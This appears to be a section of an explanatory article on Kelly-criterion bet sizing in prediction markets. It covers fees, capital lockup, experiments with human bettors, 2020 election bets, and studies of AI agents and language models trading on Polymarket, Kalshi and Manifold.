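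Some correlated bets are easy to spot. Polymarket has listed one market on who will win the 2028 US presidential election and another on which party will win it. A trader who buys a candidate in the first and the candidate's party in the second has made nearly the same bet twice. Correlation that comes from a forecaster's own errors is harder to see. Someone who uses one polling model to bet on a dozen states may think of these as separate bets, but the bets will all lose together if the polls are off in the same direction everywhere.

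The danger grows with the number of bets. For ten independent bets at a price of 0.50, each with a 60% chance of winning, the Kelly stake is just under 10% of the bankroll per bet, or 99.9% in total. Only losing all ten would nearly wipe out the bettor, and the chance of that is about 1 in 9,500. A stake that large depends heavily on the bets being independent, which hardly anyone can verify.

Howard quotes a rule of thumb from Whitrow (2007), who found that the best stakes on a few simultaneous bets are almost exactly proportional to the Kelly stakes for each bet alone. When there are more bets and the total staked approaches the whole bankroll, stakes proportional to the gap between belief and price, p − m, are a better approximation. Whitrow had no proof and called the finding tentative. The rule is a simple way to scale down a set of unrelated bets, but it doesn't account for correlation.

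A bet can also be correlated with the currency that pays it out. In *Prediction Markets* (2018), Mowshowitz describes a market on whether the cryptocurrency Ether would end the year above $500, where traders paid and collected in Ether. Ether was at $480 and YES at 74%. A YES share pays out only when Ether is worth more, and a NO share only when it is worth less. Suppose Ether would be worth three times as much if YES won as if NO won, which Mowshowitz thought plausible. Then, for people who keep most of their wealth in dollars, 75% is a fair price for an event with a 50% chance. For a Kelly bettor whose whole bankroll will stay in Ether, the exchange rate adds the same amount to the logarithm of wealth whatever the stake, so the ordinary formula still applies.

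### Fees and caps

A fee of c per share raises the price from m to m + c, so the full Kelly stake becomes

f = (p − m − c)/(1 − m − c)

Polymarket charges c = r·m(1 − m), where the rate r is 0.05 for elections, 0.01 for other politics and zero for geopolitics. Until Polymarket changed its rates in November 2026, the rate was 0.04 for both elections and other politics. Only takers, whose orders immediately match an existing offer, pay the fee. Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, uses the same formula with a rate of 0.07 in its general schedule, *Trading Fees*, and rounds the total up to the next cent. The fee for 100 shares at 50 cents is therefore $1.75, which 0xinsider's *Kalshi fees explained* matches to the February 2026 schedule. Some Kalshi markets have different rates or also charge makers, whose orders wait on the book, according to Kalshi's *Fees*.

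For a share priced at 50 cents, the fees change the full Kelly stake as follows:

| Market | Cost with fee | Stake at a 53% belief | Stake at a 60% belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, geopolitics | 50.00 cents | 6.0% | 20.0% |
| Polymarket, other politics | 50.25 cents | 5.5% | 19.6% |
| Polymarket, elections | 51.25 cents | 3.6% | 17.9% |
| Kalshi, general rate | 51.75 cents | 2.6% | 17.1% |

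The fee matters little to someone with a large edge, but Kalshi's more than halves the stake of the trader who believes 53%. Rounding can hurt small orders even more. Kalshi charges 1 cent on a single 10-cent share, a tenth of its price, but 63 cents on 100 of them. Traders can avoid Polymarket's fee by posting a limit order and waiting, but other people are most likely to accept the order after news has made it a bad bet for the trader who posted it.

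Fees on winnings need a slightly different calculation. In 2020 the American political market PredictIt took 10% of the profit on each winning bet and 5% of withdrawals. A winning 64-cent share left the buyer with 96.4 cents after the first fee and 91.6 cents after the second. Someone who deposited money for this one bet and then withdrew it needed a probability of 0.64/0.916, or about 70%, to break even. A buyer of NO at 36 cents needed the chance of YES to be below 59.5%. Anyone whose belief was between those two numbers had no reason to trade. PredictIt also did not subtract losses from profits, so a trader who won one even-money $100 bet and lost another owed a $10 fee despite having no net profit.

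PredictIt also capped each position at $850. With a belief of 80%, full Kelly on the 64-cent share was 44% of the bankroll before fees and 34% after them, so the cap constrained anyone with more than about $2,530. Such a trader's best option was to stake the full $850, for an expected profit of $123. Even a well-informed trader with $1 million could have expected to make no more than that on the bet, and could not have moved the price much.

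### Capital lockup

Money in a prediction market usually stays there until the question resolves or the trader sells. Suppose cash that the bettor keeps free would grow by a factor R in that time. A bettor who stakes f has (1 − f)R + f/m after a win and (1 − f)R after a loss. Dividing both amounts by R does not change which f is best, and it leaves 1 − f + f/(mR) and 1 − f. These are the outcomes of an ordinary bet at a price of mR, so

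f = (p − mR)/(1 − mR)

and the stake is zero if mR is at least p.

The correction is modest for ordinary bets. With a belief of 60%, a price of 0.50, a year to wait and a yearly return of 4% elsewhere, the effective price is 0.52 and the stake falls from 20% to 16.7%. On a Polymarket election market, the fee raises the effective price to 0.533 and lowers the stake to 14.3%. For near-certainties, the correction can reduce the stake to zero. A bettor who believes a 97-cent share is 99.9% safe should stake 97% of the bankroll if there is no lockup, but nothing if the share resolves in a year and free cash earns 4%, because the effective price is then above 1.

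In early 2025, Polymarket traders put the chance that Jesus Christ would return that year at about 3%. Eric Neyman's *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year* (2025) explains that capital lockup was part of the reason nobody corrected the price. Bringing it down to 1% would have meant locking up more than $1 million until the end of the year to earn about $13,000, much less than government bonds would have paid.

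It was harder to explain why anyone was buying YES. Neyman's friend Jesse Richardson, who traded on Polymarket, suggested that the buyers were betting on other traders running short of cash. If something exciting came up later in the year, NO holders would want to sell in order to bet on it, and YES holders could sell at a higher price. This had happened before. In late October 2024, Kamala Harris traded at about 0.3% in safe Republican states such as Kentucky. On election day, such prices rose to about 1.5%, five times what the October buyers had paid, although nobody thought her chances there had improved. A well-known Manifold trader who knew the largest YES holders confirmed that this was part of their reason. The other part was that Polymarket pays people for keeping offers open on both sides of a market.

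The right R for a Polymarket trader can therefore be well above what a bank pays. In the comments on *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year*, someone imagines a trader who bought NO at 97 cents and later sees a mayoral candidate priced at 70 cents, whom the trader gives an 85% chance of winning. The trader sells NO at 95 cents to buy the candidate. Each NO share would have been worth a dollar at the end of the year, so money left in NO would have grown by a factor of 1/0.95. This makes the candidate's effective price 0.70/0.95, or 0.737. Under full Kelly, a trader whose whole bankroll is in those NO shares should sell 43% of them, whereas a trader with free cash would stake 50%.

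Howard addressed the same problem when he wrote that a trader who can earn 5% a month should not accept a 5% return from a market that resolves in ten years. Money that earns 5% a month grows by a factor of 1.80 in a year, so the trader should treat a 50-cent share that resolves in a year as costing 90 cents. But the formula treats R as certain, and since profits from future bets are uncertain, traders who plug in the return they hope for will turn down too many long-running markets.

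The Jesus market resolved to NO after attracting about $3.3 million. Bloomberg's *Bet Against Christ’s Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026) put the annualised return at 5.5%, which according to Coinlive applied to people who bought NO at the market's peak in April. That was better than Treasury bonds, but the buyers also took the risk that Polymarket would resolve the question wrongly. Neyman thought this very unlikely, while commenters pointed to earlier mistakes, including a market that paid YES on a Ukrainian minerals deal that had not happened. The stake also depends heavily on small differences in belief. With three months left, the Kelly stake on a 97-cent share is 95% of the bankroll at a belief of 99.9%, 51% at 99% and 2% at 98%.

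In *Prediction Markets*, Mowshowitz describes the effect of lockup in sports betting, where people usually bet about ten times as much on a random game as on how many games the same team will win that season. Traders can treat a long-running market like a short one if they can easily sell before the end, but most long-running markets are too thinly traded for that.

Mowshowitz is even more doubtful about conditional markets, which cancel all trades and return the money if some condition is not met. Suppose YES costs 0.50, the bettor believes the probability is 60%, and cash would earn 4% over the same period. The expected profit is 20% if the bet goes ahead, but an 80% chance of cancellation reduces it to 4%. That only matches the interest the bettor gives up, so the right stake is zero. Mowshowitz used to bet on whether home or away teams would score more total runs across a day's baseball,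 and a single rained-out game would cancel bets on which he had already locked in a profit. He kept making these bets because he got his money back within a day and his edge was huge.

Platforms can reduce the cost of lockup by paying interest. Kalshi pays 3.50% a year on cash and open positions to American users with an average monthly balance of at least $250. For money that would otherwise sit in the same account, R is then close to 1, ignoring other bets the money could fund. If the user could get 4% elsewhere, Kalshi's interest raises the stake on the year-long 97-cent share from zero to about 96%. In March 2026 Polymarket was paying 4.00% on positions in 13 events, mostly elections and the fates of national leaders, but not on its market on the return of Jesus.

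## What experiments and betting records show

### A coin with known odds

People often choose bad stakes even when they know the odds exactly. In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2017) gave 61 people $25 each and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin, and told them it would land heads 60% of the time. Players could stake any part of their balance on either side at even money. They kept their final balance up to a limit of $250, which they learned about only when a bet could take them to it. Most were students of economics and finance or young professionals at financial firms.

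In Haghani and Dewey's experiment, players bet on a coin with a 60% chance of landing heads. Full Kelly means betting 20% of the balance on heads every time, starting with $5 of the initial $25. In simulations, betting any fixed share between 10% and 20% reached the payout limit 95% of the time. Only 21% of the players reached it, even counting everyone who finished with at least $200. Another 28% went bust, finishing with less than $2, and the average payout was $91. Eighteen players bet everything on a single toss, which gave them a 40% chance of losing it all if they chose heads and a 60% chance if they chose tails.

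The 95% figure applies to a player who makes about 300 tosses, roughly the most that half an hour allowed. The players averaged 119, partly because some went bust or reached the limit early. A full Kelly bettor who makes 119 tosses reaches $250 about two thirds of the time, still three times as often as the players did.

The average stake was 15% of the balance, but individual players' stakes swung between very small and very large. Someone who bets 2% five times and then 80% once also averages 15%, but their balance shrinks by about 4% per toss, whereas at a steady 15% it would grow by 1.9%. Several players thought they should raise their stakes after a loss. Two thirds bet on tails at least once, and the players who bet on tails most often tended to do so after a run of heads. Only five of the 61 had heard of Kelly, and two of those five still did badly. One barely doubled the $25, and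 the other broke even after about 100 tosses.

Because everyone knew the probability and faced the same odds, the poor results must come from the players' choices and luck, not from bad forecasts. A market trader doesn't know the true probability, and can follow the Kelly rule perfectly but still lose money because their estimate is wrong. The players also bet with someone else's money, saw each result within seconds and could not move the odds. The experiment shows that people need a staking rule, but not how well Kelly works when traders estimate the probabilities themselves.

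### The 2020 election

In October 2020 the LessWrong user deluks917 posted *Bet On Biden*, arguing that anyone who trusted the forecaster Nate Silver had to put Joe Biden's chance of winning at about 80% or higher. Biden shares cost 65 or 66 cents on PredictIt, and bookmakers outside the United States offered odds that implied a 62% or 63% chance. In the comments, deluks917 calculated that a PredictIt buyer who paid the fees and withdrew the money at once could expect to earn 12.8% in 16 days if Biden's chance was 80%, or almost 6% if it was 75%.

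He told readers which side to take but not how much to stake. With fees, a 65-cent share effectively cost 71 cents. Full Kelly was therefore 31% of the bankroll for a reader who thought the share had an 80% chance of paying out, but only 14% for one who thought it had a 75% chance, so readers who agreed that the bet was good could still choose very different stakes.

One reader spent $400 on PredictIt shares that would pay if Trump lost. Another had bet $12,000 on Biden, mostly when the two candidates' odds were about equal. A third bet 150 Australian dollars with the bookmaker Sportsbet. None of them mentioned the size of their bankroll, so we can't tell whether $12,000 was too much or too little. A European reader set aside money he was comfortable losing, calculated the Kelly bet and put "some amount" on Biden through the betting exchange Betfair. This resembles Demski's separate fund,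 though he gave neither the fund's size nor his final stake. Another comment advised people to bet all the money they were about to donate to charity, arguing that charities are not loss averse.

Sportsbet paid out early, and the Australian reader collected 235 dollars. A reader who used Augur, a market that runs on the Ethereum blockchain, expected a transaction fee of about $10, but he put off collecting his money and ended up paying about $150 more in fees. On a $500 stake at the 69 cents he was quoted, a win earns about $225, so those fees would take two thirds of the profit. Someone who bet on PredictIt through an acquaintance estimated that fees raised the effective price of Biden to 73.6 cents. For a belief of 80%, that lowers the full Kelly stake to 24% of bankroll.

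On election night, when the count looked close, one commenter concluded that the people who had called a bet on Biden at 65% a steal were overconfident. deluks917 replied that Biden was still about 75% to win, and that he had recommended betting on a win, not a landslide. Another user warned against judging the bet by one result, whichever way it went. Mowshowitz had called the odds "insane" before the vote, but in his postmortem he still preferred an estimate of about 80% to the model's higher figure.

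A Biden win was only about 1.3 times as likely if his true chance was 80% as it was if the market's 62% was right, so the result hardly helps to choose between the two estimates. It is even less useful for judging how much to stake, because larger stakes always gain more when a bet wins and lose more when it fails. At 62 cents, someone who staked everything gained 61%, a full Kelly bettor who believed 80% gained 29%, and a half Kelly bettor with the same belief gained 15%.

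In the same discussion, a commenter put Biden's chance of carrying Texas at about 65%, when the market price was around 30%, and promised a much higher expected return than on the national race. Another reader argued that the bet had no edge, citing *The Economist*'s model, which gave Biden 26% there. Full Kelly on the commenter's numbers stakes half the bankroll, so a bettor who trusted that one forecast would have lost half their money when Trump won Texas. One state's result doesn't prove the commenter's estimate wrong, just as the national result didn't prove deluks917 right.

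### AI agents and language models

Terminator2, an AI agent that trades on Manifold, publishes its staking rule as an online calculator. The rule uses quarter Kelly, stakes less on markets that take longer to resolve, and keeps 40 mana in reserve for new opportunities. For a bettor who puts the probability at 65% when the price is 0.40, quarter Kelly is 10.4% of the bankroll. The page recommends limit orders for bets over 25 mana, since even a correctly sized bet can push the price of a thinly traded market past the bettor's estimate. The page gives no data for its claim that most serious bettors use quarter Kelly or less.

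Several studies have measured how well language models bet. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models real money to trade with. Grady and colleagues had five models bet on a simulated season of English Premier League football. Gu and colleagues applied different staking rules to 94,453 forecasts of Kalshi and Polymarket events. *Beyond Forecasting* replays the past decisions of a Polymarket trading agent.

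| Study | Staking rule | Starting bankroll | Bets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Models' own choice, at most 15% per market | $10,000 each | Kalshi, 57 days in early 2026 | Losses of 16.0% to 30.8% |
| Grady and colleagues | Models' own choice, sometimes fractional Kelly | Rescaled to £100,000 | Simulated 2023–24 season | Average losses of 7.9% to 89.6% |
| Gu and colleagues | Full Kelly, with borrowing allowed | Simulated | Past markets, 18 model variants | About −100% for 17, about +1,247% for one |
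| *Beyond Forecasting* | Quarter Kelly, with limits | About $1,000 | 42 past trades | +15.9% of the money staked |

The models in *Prediction Arena* did not have to follow a formula. Zhang and colleagues imposed the 15% limit so that no single trade could ruin a model, but they acknowledged that it might hold back a model that was right. Their example is a 60-cent share in an event with a 90% chance. Full Kelly would stake 75% of the bankroll on that share, and even quarter Kelly would stake 19%. On Polymarket, where they could search for their own markets, the six models lost an average of only 1.1% in a month, although one of them never traded.

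The AI models betting on football were told to maximize the long-run growth of their bankrolls, and nearly all of them discussed Kelly. But in 9 of the 25 runs the model used no principled staking rule to place its bets, and in 7 it wrote Kelly code that it never used. In one run, Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct quarter-Kelly function, but its betting program never called it. That run ended with an accidental stake of about £114,000 on Burnley against Luton, 98% of the model's remaining money. Claude Opus 4.6 consistently used fractional Kelly and never went broke, but it still lost 11.2% on average.

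Better staking could have reduced these losses but not turned them into profits, because all five models' probabilities were less accurate than the bookmakers' odds. GPT-5.4, the best performer, trailed the bookmakers' log score by an average of 0.016 per bet. A full Kelly bettor with that gap would lose about 1.6% of the bankroll per bet even at fair odds, and would have about 16% left after 115 bets, GPT-5.4's average. GPT-5.4 kept 92% with smaller stakes. In one run it concluded that it had no edge and bet pennies for the rest of the season. The correct stake was zero, but the rules required every model to place at least one bet on each match day.

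In Gu and colleagues' simulation of full Kelly betting, five of the 18 model variants beat the market on the Brier score, but four of those five lost practically everything. These losses may not be strong evidence against full Kelly, because the formula printed in the paper is wrong for NO shares. It divides the gap between belief and price by 1 − m for every bet, where m is the price of YES, but the correct divisor for a NO share is m. Suppose YES costs 95 cents and the model gives it a 90% probability. The correct stake on NO is 5.3% of the bankroll, but the printed formula gives 100%, on a bet with a 90% chance of losing by the model's estimate. If the simulation used the formula as printed, bets like this could have ruined even an accurate forecaster.

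Gu and colleagues also tested a version that divided a fixed budget among the bets in proportion to the same formula, without reinvesting the winnings. The five accurate models then made 11% to 18%, so they were mostly betting on the right side and had lost their money because the compounding version staked too much at a time. A simpler rule, which divides a fixed budget in proportion to the gap between belief and price, earned these models 26% to 39%. These returns on a fixed budget can't be compared directly with the growth of a bankroll that is fully reinvested.

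The team also tried this simpler rule with real money. Gemini 3 turned $200 into $360.67 on Kalshi in 26 days. Two markets, one on executive orders and one on the American oil reserve, produced about 40% of the profit. Without the three best and three worst trades, the return falls from 80% to 24%.

Only *Beyond Forecasting* reports a clearly positive result for fractional Kelly. On the same 42 trades, quarter Kelly earned 15.9% of the money staked, while a flat $10 per trade lost 4.7%, so the larger Kelly stakes must have gone to the better trades. Removing any one trade leaves quarter Kelly's return between 12.7% and 19.0%, so the profit doesn't depend on a single trade.

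The agent's forecasts were poor, however. Their average squared error on the selected trades that had resolved was 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% to everything. Staking in proportion to the gap between belief and price had lost 55.5% on the full set of 58 trades, before the agent's filters removed its weakest ideas. So the agent's largest disagreements with the market were mostly mistakes in the full set but mostly correct in the filtered set of 42. The filters may work well, but the difference could also be luck in a sample this small. A larger replay of 132 trades earned 5.9% with flat stakes but did not test Kelly.

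### Trading records

Blockchain and exchange records cover far more bettors than these experiments. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026), for example, uses a dataset that matches Polymarket trades to their outcomes and estimates how much each wallet has gained or lost. It notes that a wallet is not necessarily a person, since one trader can use several and several traders can share one. The records therefore don't show anyone's bankroll. They also don't show what probability a trader had in mind.

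*Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that the top 1% of more than 3.1 million Polymarket wallets accounted for 79.2% of the money traded. Only three of the 100 wallets that traded the most money were also among the 100 that traded in the most events. A Kelly bettor with an edge in many unrelated markets would spread their bankroll across them, but a wallet that concentrates on a few may belong to a specialist or to someone who spreads the rest of their money over other wallets.

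Frequent traders did better in Kalshi's election markets, according to *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026). Those who traded once lost 55.9% of the money they traded, those with 11 to 100 trades lost 9.5%, and those with more than 5,000 made 1.5%. Skilled bet sizing might contribute, but so might better forecasts, faster reactions to news, lower trading costs, or the tendency of people who keep losing to stop trading.

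*Beyond Profit Rankings* (2026) follows Polymarket wallets that its method identifies as likely "smart money". In one week of October 2026, additions to existing positions made up 55.3% of the recorded observations, and new positions made up 11.5%. A Kelly bettor whose own purchases move the price might well buy in small steps like this, but someone who doubles down after the price falls, as some of the coin players did after a loss, might do the same.

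None of these studies measures how many traders use Kelly. Even a complete record of one person's bankroll would not show whether they bet full or half Kelly, because a half Kelly bettor whose probability estimate is far from the market price can make exactly the same trades as a full Kelly bettor whose estimate is closer to it.

A trader's profits don't show whether the stakes were the right size. A trader with excellent forecasts can get rich despite overbetting, and a trader with no edge loses money at any stake above zero. To judge the stakes, an observer would need to know the trader's true winning rate. At even money, the Kelly stake is 20% of the bankroll for a trader who wins 60% of bets and 10% for one who wins 55%, but it takes nearly 400 resolved bets at similar odds to distinguish those rates with reasonable confidence.

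The task is easier when bettors take their probabilities from a public source. One commenter on *Bet On Biden* proposed comparing FiveThirtyEight's past forecasts with the betting prices of the time and checking whether Kelly bets on them would have made money. Another recommended using the state forecasts because there have been few presidential elections, although those forecasts are correlated. Metaculus forecasts would allow the same test on many more subjects. The test should use only forecasts published before each bet, and should pair forecast questions only with betting markets that resolve by the same rules.
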